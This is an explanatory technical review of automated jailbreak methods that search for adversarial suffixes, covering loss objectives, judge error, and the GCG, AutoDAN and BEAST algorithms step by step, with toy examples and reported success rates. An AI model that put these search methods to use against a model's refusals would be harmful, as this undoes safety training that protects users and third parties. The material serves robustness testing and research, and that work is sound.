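# Searching for adversarial suffixes token by token: beam search, tree search and their cost

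## The search problem, and why every suffix cannot be tried

An adversarial suffix is text added to the end of an otherwise unchanged request to make a language model answer what its safety training would lead it to refuse. The suffix often looks like gibberish because a program chose it for its effect on the model's output, not for its meaning. Before 2023, people wrote most such tricks, known as jailbreaks, by hand, and attempts to automate the work had mostly failed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then showed that a program could reliably find working suffixes for open models. Later research sought faster searches that needed less computation. Researchers use these programs to measure how well a model's refusals withstand attack.

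A suffix is a sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A search program picks each token from the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of tens of thousands of tokens. It scores candidate suffixes against a target model, the model whose refusal it tries to overcome, and keeps those that score well. The search is hard because the quantity that matters takes too much computation to calculate, and because there are far too many candidates to try them all.

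### Where the suffix sits in the prompt

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

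Chat models continue a sequence of tokens, just as models without chat training do, according to *Chat templates*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used model library. A template turns the conversation into one long sequence by placing special tokens between the messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as reserved vocabulary entries that mark structure and have no linguistic content. A typical prompt contains, in order, the developer's system message, a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, the suffix, and a marker that opens the model's turn, where the reply starts. The user controls only the request and the suffix, so the suffix is the last user-written text before the reply.

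Developers teach refusal after the main training, by fine-tuning the model on example replies and on preferences between replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful test requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The opening strongly affects whether the rest of the reply is harmful. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of the same model, which had no safety training, to start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they forced safety-trained models to start with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

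Those were small models from 2023 and early 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the pattern as a known property of current models, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this claim, so it adds little independent evidence. Suffix searches depend on the pattern because if a suffix gets the reply past its first few tokens without a refusal, the rest of the answer often follows.

### The goal and its stand-in

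Write $r$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y$ for a reply. A judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether a reply counts as a success; let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. The searcher would like the suffix that maximises

$$G(s) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid r, s)\, h(y),$$

which is the probability of a harmful reply. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, set out the objective in this form, with a graded harm score where this version has a yes-or-no verdict.

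The sum runs over every reply the model could give. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, calculate that even a 20-token reply can take $10^{20}$ forms if the software picks among only the ten most probable tokens at each step. A searcher can instead sample some replies and average their scores, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, point out that nearly every sample scores zero early in a search, so the scores don't show where to search next. Suppose one suffix yields a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and a better one yields it once in 1,000. If the searcher takes 100 samples from each, all 200 will score zero about nine times out of ten, and the two suffixes will look identical.

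Most methods therefore optimise something that takes less compute to evaluate. They fix a target string, a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and look for the suffix that makes this string most probable as the start of the reply. One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the target's tokens, so there is no need to generate a reply and have a judge assess it. Zou and colleagues preferred an opening to a complete harmful answer because many different answers would do, and because a complete answer would tie the suffix to one request. They also decided against targeting the first word alone, because a suffix could then make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke, and the reply would be useless to the attacker. Repeating the request in the target guards against that.

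The score is a loss, a number the search tries to lower. For a target string of $H$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$ it is the negative log-probability

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid r, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

*Snare* (2026), a paper about a defence, still uses the same sum, and *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) averages it over a set of training requests to find a universal suffix, a single suffix for many requests.

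In this harmless example with invented numbers, the target string is "tea is ready", which is three tokens long, and the program compares two suffixes.

| | p(tea) | p(is), after "tea" | p(ready), after "tea is" | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.048 | 3.04 |
| Suffix B | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.072 | 2.63 |

For suffix A the loss is $-\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.30 - \ln 0.40 = 0.92 + 1.20 + 0.92 = 3.04$, which equals $-\ln 0.048$. Suffix B has the lower loss, so the search selects it. But the reply opens with "tea" only 8% of the time under B, against 40% under A. With greedy decoding, if any other first token had a probability above 8% under B, the model would choose that token and never produce the target.

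In searches against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Liao and Sun (2024) found in *AmpleGCG* that when a suffix had a low loss but still failed, the loss on the first target token was much higher than on the later ones. The model's reply began with a word like "Sorry" and continued as a refusal.

Even a target string that does appear may not bring a harmful answer with it. Let $T$ be the event that the reply starts with the target string. Then

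$$G(s) = P(T)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid T) + \big(1 - P(T)\big)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not } T),$$

where every term depends on the suffix, and the loss measures only $P(T)$. Geisler and colleagues show a case on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B in which the search pushed the probability of the target opening above 60%, and the model then finished the answer harmlessly. There $P(\text{harmful} \mid T)$ was the problem.

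Conversely, a suffix with a high loss can succeed by eliciting an opening that nobody chose as a target. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the stiff "Sure, here's" formula is hard to elicit because it is unlike what many modern models would write. Liao and Sun tested every candidate their search had produced, not just the one with the lowest loss. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share with at least one success rose from 20% to 77%, and each of those requests had on average some 12,300 distinct working suffixes. Suffixes with a lower loss did succeed more often, so the loss is a useful guide on average but a bad way to choose the single best candidate.

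Geisler and colleagues measured the effect of the mismatch by keeping the search procedure and replacing the loss with an estimate of $G(s)$. They computed the estimate from a handful of replies, some sampled and some supplied to start the search. The success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 2% to 50% on a version of that model with a defence called circuit breakers.

Xu and colleagues work out exactly how the two objectives relate. Treat the suffix as if it could vary continuously. The gradient of $G$ is $\sum_y h(y)\,\nabla p(y \mid r,s)$, and $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, so dividing by $G$ gives

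$$\nabla_s \log G(s) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla_s \log p(y \mid r, s), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{p(y \mid r, s)\,h(y)}{G(s)}.$$

With a yes-or-no judge, $\pi$ is the model's own distribution of replies with the harmless ones removed. The best direction for the real goal is therefore an average of the directions that raise the probability of each harmful reply, weighted by how likely the model already is to give that reply. A fixed target string replaces this average with one reply picked in advance. The identity holds only at a given suffix, since $\pi$ changes with the suffix, and sampling from $\pi$ is hard for the same reason that estimating $G$ is hard.

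A better objective may not remove every limit. Beyer and colleagues sampled many replies at successive stages of searches against Llama 3.1 8B. As the search went on, the model refused less often, but the replies that were not refusals became hardly any more harmful. The researchers had expected this from the target-string loss, which rewards only compliance, but they saw very similar curves with Geisler and colleagues' objective and could not explain why.

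### Success rates and judges

Part of Liao and Sun's jump in attack success rate (ASR) from 20% to 77% comes from a change in how successes are counted. ASR is the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as a success. The lower figure allows one suffix per request, while the higher one counts a request as broken if any suffix in a huge pool works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these two kinds of rate measure different things and that comparing them gives little evidence about which attack is stronger. If one try succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For $q = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the number of samples per request in one published comparison, this probability is 98%.

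Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack. They sent it 160 unmodified requests, sampled 50 replies to each at a very random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. That figure overstates the model's weakness because, as they point out, many of the requests were hardly harmful. Even so, any suffix search that reports the best of many attempts should beat this baseline.

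The judge is another source of error. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule counts a page of nonsense as a success and rejects a harmful answer that mentions in passing that something is illegal. Many later studies use a language model as the judge. Beyer and colleagues' judge, for example, scores each reply from 0 to 1, and they count a request as broken if any sampled reply scores above 0.5.

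Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of judge error into one line. Let $\alpha$ be the true success probability, TPR the fraction of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the fraction of failures that it wrongly accepts. Then the expected ASR for single tries is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures, an attack that works 5% of the time will show an ASR of 14%. The two error rates can also differ between models and between attacks, so the same judge can make two equally robust models look different.

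*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judge models against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance. The sample included only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Accuracy would presumably be higher over all replies, most of which are plain refusals, but I don't find that very reassuring because the attack success rate is based on the flagged replies.

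### What the searcher can see

Computing the loss requires more access than a chat window gives. With white-box access, the search program has the model's weights, so it can compute the probability of any token. It can also compute gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if a given suffix token changed. With black-box access, the program gets only replies and cannot compute this loss. It must either score the replies directly or find suffixes on an open model and rely on transfer, meaning success on a model that the search did not optimise against. Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred to commercial chatbots.

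Some services give partial access, returning the probabilities of a few tokens along with the text. How much this helps depends on the objective. An objective based on a long target string needs a probability at every position. Beyer and colleagues also try an objective that involves only the first token of the reply, which they note is fairly easy to compute with partial access.

### How many suffixes there are

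Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^L$ possible suffixes of length $L$. A machine that scored 1,000 suffixes a second would need $32{,}000^L / 1{,}000$ seconds to try them all.

| Suffix length | Number of suffixes | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 12 days |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^13 | about 1,000 years |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 33 million years |
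| 20 | 1.3 × 10^90 | 4 × 10^79 years |
| 40 | 1.6 × 10^180 | 5 × 10^169 years |

Liao and Sun's suffixes have 20 tokens, the default length in Zou and colleagues' method. Faster hardware barely helps, since each extra token multiplies the work by 32,000. A machine a million times faster would try every suffix of length 3 in nine hours, but would need 33 years for length 4 and about a million years for length 5. A smaller vocabulary doesn't make the search feasible either, because even 1,000 permitted tokens give $10^{120}$ suffixes of length 40. The times above are for scoring the stand-in, which takes less compute than scoring the real goal, where the sum over replies would have to be repeated for every suffix.

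Some huge search spaces can be searched without trying every option. Once a partial route is longer than the shortest complete route found so far, a route planner can drop every route that begins that way without missing the shortest one, because extending a route only makes it longer. A search for the most probable text can rule out continuations in the same way, because each added token multiplies the probability by at most one.

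Adding a token to the suffix can raise or lower the loss, because the suffix is part of the condition in $p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid r, s)$, not part of the target string whose probability is computed. In the tea example, suppose the one-token suffix "lamp" has a loss of 6.0 and "river" a loss of 4.0. A search that dropped "lamp" for its higher loss could miss "lamp seven", which might have a loss of 2.1 while the best two-token suffix starting with "river" only reaches 3.5. Discarding "lamp" safely would require a lower bound on the loss of every suffix that starts with it. The formula guarantees only that the loss is at least zero, which isn't enough to rule out any suffix.

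Practical methods therefore rely on the heuristic that a suffix with a fairly low loss is likely to have better ones close by, or better ones that begin with the same tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), Zou and colleagues' method, keeps a suffix of fixed length and swaps its tokens, while beam search builds the suffix from left to right and keeps the few best partial versions. Either can discard the start of the best suffix without any sign of it. One working suffix proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search rules out only the candidates it tried, an asymmetry that Lin and colleagues describe in searches over replies.

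## 2023: swapping tokens in a fixed-length suffix, and the first left-to-right search

A 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, because each of the 20 positions can take any of the 31,999 other tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. Scoring a swap exactly takes a forward pass, which is one run of the model over the prompt and the target string. At 1,000 passes a second, trying every swap would take almost 11 minutes for each change to the suffix, and nearly four days for the 500 changes in a standard GCG run. GCG instead tries 512 swaps per change, using the gradient to decide which ones are worth trying. Researchers had worked out most of this technique before 2023, mainly for other purposes.

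### Estimating a swap without trying it

The starting point is *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for fooling a program that sorted news articles by topic. The program read text one character at a time, and the researchers wanted it to mislabel an article after they had changed only a few characters. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character in use is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ then means lowering one entry from 1 to 0 and raising another from 0 to 1. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, the swap changes the loss by roughly

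$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_b - g_a.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give this estimate for every swap at every position. A suffix search uses the same formula as HotFlip but looks for swaps that lower the loss rather than raise it.

HotFlip ranked edits by these estimates alone. To combine several edits, it ran a beam search that kept ten edited versions of an article at a time. With this search, the classifier was at least 90% confident in a wrong label for more than 90% of the articles. A greedy search, which keeps only one version, did worse.

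Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the gradient to build prompts that reveal what a language model has learned. Their program works on one position at a time. It shortlists the tokens with the best gradient-based estimates, runs the model on each of them, and keeps the one with the best exact score. For judging whether a film review is positive, the best prompt it found for the model RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. This prompt gave 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a sensible prompt written by the researchers. Gibberish can therefore appear even when the goal isn't an attack, because a search that scores only the effect of a text does not favour readable text.

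The third forerunner, ARCA, looks for prompts that make a model produce a given output. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a gradient taken at the current token is less accurate for tokens far from it. ARCA therefore tries several random tokens in the slot and averages the gradients taken at each. In tests with three-token outputs from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, ARCA found a working prompt 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. Both rates exclude outputs that no run of any method could produce. The averaging was the only relevant difference in this test, so the quality of the gradient estimate matters.

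### One step of GCG

GCG starts from an arbitrary 20-token suffix and repeats the following step 500 times.

1. The program runs the model on the request, the suffix and the target string, and computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions.
2. For each position it lists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It makes 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy it picks a position at random and puts in a random token from that position's list.
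4. It computes the exact loss of all 512 copies, keeps the copy with the lowest loss and discards the rest.

Here is part of a step with invented vocabulary and numbers. The target string is "tea is ready", the suffix is "cloud river seven" with a loss of 5.0, and the program considers replacing "river".

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | Exact change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoon | −1.9 | +0.6 | 5.6 |
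| garden | −1.1 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| violet | −0.7 | −1.3 | 3.7 |
| north | +0.2 | −1.6 | 3.4 |

A program that chose swaps by gradient alone would pick "spoon" and make the suffix worse. If the shortlist holds three tokens and the batch includes them all, exact scoring picks "violet" instead. But exact scoring cannot pick "north", the best swap, because the gradient kept it off the shortlist.

In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues wrote it, step 4 compares the 512 copies only with each other, not with the suffix they came from, so the program moves to the best copy even if it is worse than the old suffix. The loss can rise from one step to the next, which sometimes helps the search get out of a dead end.

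### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

A gradient describes how the loss changes when a number changes very slightly. For example, the entry for "violet" might rise from 0 to 0.01 while the entry for "river" falls from 1 to 0.99, but no text corresponds to those values. A real swap moves the entries all the way between 0 and 1, and the loss can curve or reverse direction along the way. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, attribute the fact that gradients help less here than in most of machine learning to this combination of discrete tokens and an irregular loss. They also found suffixes without using any gradients from the target model, so those gradients are helpful but not required.

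Each estimate also assumes that the other 19 tokens stay as they are, which is a second source of error. Two swaps that each look good can cancel each other out when made together. GCG avoids this by changing a single token per step and then recomputing the gradient, but it can still miss two swaps that look bad separately and work well together.

Zou and colleagues tested two methods, PEZ and GBDA, that make many small continuous adjustments and convert the result back into tokens. Neither could make a model output any of the exact strings in the test. AutoPrompt, which checks its shortlist exactly, succeeded on some. AutoPrompt picks one position and tries 512 tokens there, while GCG, which is otherwise the same, spreads its 512 trials over all positions. Both use the same number of forward passes, but GCG did much better, probably because many positions have no good replacement at any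 given moment and AutoPrompt uses a whole batch on whichever one it has chosen.

### Why GCG follows one candidate

After each batch, GCG discards 511 suffixes, including any that were nearly as good as the best. The method is based on greedy coordinate descent, a standard procedure that keeps one current solution and improves one component at a time. Following several suffixes would require a separate gradient for each. With the same number of forward passes, which make up most of the computation, a search with two suffixes would also have to try half as many swaps on each or take half as many steps.

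Because GCG can replace any token at a later step, keeping a single candidate is less risky than it sounds. But GCG can't return to a discarded suffix that differs from the current one in several places unless a series of single swaps happens to lead there. Later variants mostly adjust other parts of the procedure. For example, *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) steadies the search by carrying over gradient information from earlier steps.

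### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built a two-part test set called AdvBench, with harmful strings that the model must reproduce exactly and harmful requests that it must make a reasonable attempt to answer. The table gives success rates in percent on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with much weaker refusals.

| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna | 25 | 88 |
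| Exact string | Llama 2 | 3 | 57 |
| One suffix per request | Vicuna | 95 | 99 |
| One suffix per request | Llama 2 | 45 | 56 |
| Universal suffix, new requests | Vicuna | 98 | 98 |
| Universal suffix, new requests | Llama 2 | 35 | 84 |

To find universal suffixes, GCG sums the losses over 25 requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than using all 25 from the start.

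On Llama 2, a suffix made for one request worked 56% of the time, but a universal suffix worked on 84% of requests not used in the search. Working suffixes must therefore have existed for many of the requests on which the single-request search failed. However, the universal search does more computation per step because it scores each candidate on up to 25 requests.

Other groups got lower success rates with GCG. Paulus and colleagues reran it with its published settings and matched the original single-request result on Vicuna, at 99%, but got 24% on Llama 2 instead of 56%. Their universal suffixes worked on 37% of new requests to Vicuna and 1% of new requests to Llama 2, compared with 98% and 84% originally. They judged success with a longer list of refusal phrases, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. GCG's success against weakly defended models is well established, but its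 Llama 2 results depend heavily on the set-up.

The result that drew the most attention was that suffixes transferred between models. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models, two versions each of Vicuna and Guanaco, and sent it to commercial chatbots. It worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. At least one of several suffixes worked on 87%, 47% and 2% of requests respectively. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which Zou and colleagues suggest made OpenAI's models easier targets. All these systems are now several generations old, so the numbers are only of historical interest.

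### AutoDAN: one token at a time

GCG's gibberish suffixes were easy for software to detect because their perplexity is thousands of times higher than that of ordinary prompts. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Adding a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss helped only partly, probably because of the fixed-length format. A token in the middle of a sentence has to fit the words on both sides, so a search that swaps one token at a time can rarely get from one readable sentence to another without passing through unreadable ones.

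*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2023) dropped the fixed length and wrote the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes text. Each new token then only has to fit the tokens before it, and a language model's next-token probabilities measure that fit. Liu and colleagues published an unrelated genetic method with the same name in the same month.

Let $s$ be the suffix so far, $v$ a possible next token and $t$ the target string. AutoDAN chooses $v$ in two stages. The first stage ranks the whole vocabulary by

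$$A(v) = w_1\, d_v + \log p(v \mid r, s),$$

where $d_v$ is the gradient entry for $v$, an estimate of how much the token would help the target string, and the second term measures how natural the token is as a continuation. The 512 tokens with the highest values form the shortlist. The second stage replaces the estimate with the real quantity and scores each of the 512 by

$$B(v) = w_2 \log p(t \mid r, s, v) + \log p(v \mid r, s).$$

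The program then draws one token at random, strongly favouring high values of $B$.

AutoDAN needs a token in the new slot to compute the gradient, so it begins with a random one. This makes the first shortlist unreliable, so the program puts the chosen token into the slot, takes a new gradient there and repeats both stages. When a token ranks first for the second time, usually after about four rounds, the program fixes that token and moves on to the next slot.

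Adding the two terms has the useful side effect that the target string influences the choice of word mainly where many words would sound natural. After "the kettle is", dozens of words are about equally natural, so a small advantage in making the target string more likely is enough to decide between them. After "once upon a", the word "time" is so much more probable than anything else that the same advantage changes nothing.

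The suffixes stay readable mainly because the first stage keeps most unnatural tokens off the shortlist. The second stage offers little protection against gibberish on its own. Zhu and colleagues set $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 100$. With a weight of 100, a token that makes the target string just 5% more probable gains about 5 points in $B$, enough to beat a rival more than 100 times as natural. Consistent with this, the perplexity of the suffixes rose above 100 in experiments that removed the fluency term from the first stage. The attack almost never succeeded without the target term in either stage.

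### A beam of width one

AutoDAN amounts to a beam search with a beam width of one, meaning that it keeps only one partial suffix after each step. Its branching factor, the number of next tokens it tries for each partial suffix, is large. It scores 512 candidates in each round, and Paulus and colleagues put the total at 2,048 per token, over four rounds. Unlike a textbook search, AutoDAN draws up a new shortlist in each round and picks the winner with some randomness.

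AutoDAN also has a limited way to undo earlier choices. Both AutoDAN and GCG save the suffixes they produce along the way, and Zhu and colleagues report the one that worked on the most training requests. AutoDAN's earlier suffixes are shorter versions of the final one, so choosing one of them removes tokens from the end but can't fix the beginning.

### What AutoDAN gained

Zhu and colleagues compared three methods on Vicuna-7B. The success rates are for requests that the search had not used.

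| Method | Perplexity of suffix | Success, optimised on 1 request | Success, optimised on 25 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 44% | 96% |
| GCG with perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 34% | 87% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 78% | 88% |

A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. The median for real user prompts was 126, so AutoDAN's text was more predictable than a typical user prompt, and it passed perplexity filters that stopped GCG's universal suffixes. Some of AutoDAN's suffixes resembled tricks people had invented, such as moving the request into a fictional setting, although the objective has no term that specifically rewards them.

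AutoDAN's readable suffixes also worked better than GCG's on new requests when the search had used only one request. This may be because gibberish exploits quirks of a particular prompt, while an instruction in plain language applies to many. GCG was ahead again when the search used 25 requests, which fits that explanation because a suffix that works on 25 prompts can't rely on the quirks of one. AutoDAN's suffixes also transferred better to GPT-3.5. When optimised on Vicuna alone, they got past its refusals 66% of the time, compared with 17% for GCG's.

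These rates are somewhat too high because the judge only checked for refusal phrases. When two of the researchers read 200 of Vicuna's replies to AutoDAN suffixes, they counted 86% as successes, compared with 97% under the phrase check.

Llama 2 was harder to attack. To reach a 35% success rate on new requests, Zhu and colleagues had to raise $w_2$ to 150, which increased perplexity to about 770. With $w_2$ at 70, perplexity was about 200, but the success rate fell to 10%. On the requests used in the search, they report success rates of 31% for AutoDAN and 33% for GCG, but these come from too few runs to show that the methods perform equally well. The reported standard deviations are exactly what four successes in thirteen runs for AutoDAN and one in three for GCG would produce.

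### What it cost in time

On Vicuna-7B, a GCG step took 4.4 seconds on an A100 GPU. An AutoDAN step took slightly less time for suffixes under 20 tokens, but about twice as long at 100 to 150 tokens because the model has more text to process. AutoDAN usually reached its highest success rate within 50 tokens, which took about 200 steps, or roughly 15 minutes. The two methods were about equally fast for a single request, but AutoDAN was slower for a universal suffix. GCG can start with one request and add the others gradually, while AutoDAN has to consider them all from the first token because it never revisits that token.

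Paulus and colleagues found that a suffix for a single request took 20 to 23 minutes and a universal one about six hours, with little difference between the methods. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) used a different graphics card, and their paper, *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, reports that AutoDAN took more than an hour per request on Vicuna-7B. It succeeded on 20% of requests when stopped after one minute and on 32% when stopped after two. At four rounds per token and a few seconds per round, AutoDAN can probably produce only a handful of tokens in a minute.

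### Early choices that cannot be undone

In the earlier example, "river" was a better one-token suffix than "lamp", but "lamp seven" beat every two-token suffix that began with "river". Fluency aside, AutoDAN would almost certainly choose "river" and could then never reach "lamp seven". GCG could still recover, because it can swap "river" for "lamp" at any step. If its suffix were "river seven", that swap would lower the loss immediately. AutoDAN's suffixes are readable because it never changes a token that later tokens depend on, so it cannot simply adopt GCG's swaps.

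Keeping several partial suffixes is another way to avoid this problem. A search that kept both "river" and "lamp" for one more token would find "lamp seven". Paulus and colleagues built their own left-to-right search and report that the greedy version often ended with a worse suffix and that keeping several partial suffixes improved the results significantly.

With AutoDAN's way of choosing tokens, keeping ten partial suffixes would require scoring 20,480 candidates for every token added, as well as computing the gradients. A wider search would first need a way to decide which tokens to try with less computation.

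## February 2024: how beam search builds a suffix

Sadasivan and colleagues published BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) in February 2024, four months after AutoDAN. It uses no gradients and gets its candidate tokens with almost no extra computation. At each step, it samples a few next tokens from the target model's own next-token probabilities, scores each extended suffix, and keeps the best 15 or so. With the standard settings, a 40-token suffix takes 8,775 scorings, which GCG gets through in 17 of its 500 steps.

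### The algorithm line by line

The chat template places fixed text before and after the suffix. The text before it ends with the request, and the text after it closes the user's turn and opens the model's. The program also needs a beam width $k_1$, a branching factor $k_2$, a maximum length $L$ and a loss.

1. The program runs the model on the front part of the frame and draws $k_1$ different tokens according to their probabilities. Each one becomes a one-token partial suffix. The program does not score these.
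2. For each partial suffix, it runs the model on the front part plus that suffix, draws $k_2$ different next tokens, and appends each to its own copy. This gives $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates, all one token longer than before.
3. It adds the back part of the frame to every candidate and computes the loss of the target string as the start of the reply.
4. It keeps the $k_1$ candidates with the lowest loss and discards the rest.
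5. It compares the best survivor with the best suffix from all earlier steps and stores whichever has the lower loss.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the suffixes are $L$ tokens long, then returns the stored suffix.

The program draws tokens while the user's turn is still open, so the model's probabilities describe what a user might write next. If the program closed the turn first, it would draw the opening words of a reply instead. It closes the turn before scoring because it has to measure the target string's probability as the start of a reply.

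Closing the turn also means the program scores every partial suffix as if it were finished. The first 12 tokens of a planned 40-token suffix get the loss they would have if the user's message ended there, which doesn't account for how the next 28 tokens could change it.

One benefit is that the program can stop at any point and still have a usable suffix. The code released with *BEAST* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) accepts a time limit in seconds for this purpose. The returned suffix can have any length from 2 to $L$, and one-token suffixes are excluded only because the program never scores them. The version in *Claudini* (2026), a study that adapts many published attacks to a common test, instead keeps the best full-length suffix.

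The loss in BEAST is the perplexity of the target string. For a target of $H$ tokens, this is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(s)}{H}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the negative log-probability from before. In the "tea is ready" example, the losses of 3.04 and 2.63 become perplexities of 2.75 and 2.40. For a single request the change makes no difference to the search, because $H$ is fixed and the order of the candidates stays the same.

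### Why the candidates take so little computation

BEAST replaces AutoDAN's gradient ranking and repeated scoring with a random draw. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that the draw needs hardly any extra computation, because one forward pass can both score a candidate and supply the probabilities for its next token. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. When the program runs the model on a candidate followed by the back part of the frame and the target string, the next-token probabilities at the end of the candidate are therefore the same as if nothing followed it.

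The published algorithm runs the model separately for the draws, which at width 15 and length 40 adds 586 short passes to the 8,775 scorings. A program that reuses its scoring passes for the draws needs 16 extra passes, one for the first draw and 15 for the one-token suffixes, which have no scoring pass to reuse.

*TROPT* (2026), an open framework that reimplements many of these searches, classifies BEAST as a black-box attack because it uses no gradients. This definition is looser than one that limits the attacker to seeing the model's replies, since BEAST needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token and for each token of the target string.

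### One step with numbers

Suppose the request is "Describe the kitchen", the target string is "tea is ready", and the beam width and branching factor are both two. The first draw gave the one-token suffixes "and" and "with". The program now draws two continuations of each suffix. All numbers are invented.

| Partial suffix | Token drawn | Probability of the token | Loss with the turn closed |
|---|---|---|---|
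| and | the | 0.31 | 4.1 |
| and | kettle | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| with | a | 0.40 | 3.8 |
| with | warm | 0.03 | 3.3 |

The program keeps "and kettle" and "with warm", although a user would be far more likely to write "and the" or "with a". It uses probability only to draw candidate tokens, then chooses which to keep by loss alone.

In the next step, the program draws continuations of "Describe the kitchen and kettle" and "Describe the kitchen with warm". The unusual words are now part of the text the model continues, so later draws tend to fit them. After "with warm", for example, the model might well assign high probability to "lights" or "colours".

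### What keeps the suffix readable

Unlike AutoDAN, BEAST has no explicit term for fluency. Its suffixes stay fairly readable only because unlikely tokens rarely make it into the draw.

The branching factor determines how rare that is. In a vocabulary of five words, for example, the model might give "is" a probability of 0.60, "was" 0.25, "seems" 0.10, "lamp" 0.04 and "violet" 0.01. The chance of getting "violet" is 1% with one draw. Because the program never draws the same token twice for the same partial suffix, that chance rises to 3% with two draws, 8% with three and 23% with four. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so 15 draws don't come close to exhausting it, but more draws still let in more odd tokens, which the search can then select based on their loss.

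The published BEAST algorithm draws from the full distribution, so even a very unlikely token can appear, and *TROPT* implements it the same way. Some descriptions suggest otherwise. Sadasivan and colleagues compare $k_2$ to the top-k setting of a chatbot, which restricts sampling to the $k$ most probable tokens, and Cardoso and colleagues describe the draw as top-k sampling. In the example above, "violet" appears in 3% of draws from the full distribution but could never appear under top-k sampling with a branching factor of two. Over hundreds of draws from the full distribution, a search will sample many tokens this unlikely.

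Step 4 weakens this protection. If improbable tokens tend to change the model's reply more than ordinary ones do, the surviving candidates will contain a higher proportion of them than those sampled, and the effect will accumulate over 40 steps. Sadasivan and colleagues did find that suffixes became less readable as they raised the width and branching factor together.

The conference version of the paper adds a variant in which the program chooses only every $n$th token by its loss and samples the rest from the model as usual. With $n = 5$ and 40 rounds, the suffix has 200 tokens, 40 of them chosen by the search. Sadasivan and colleagues report that this improves readability without lowering the success rate, though a run takes about twice as long.

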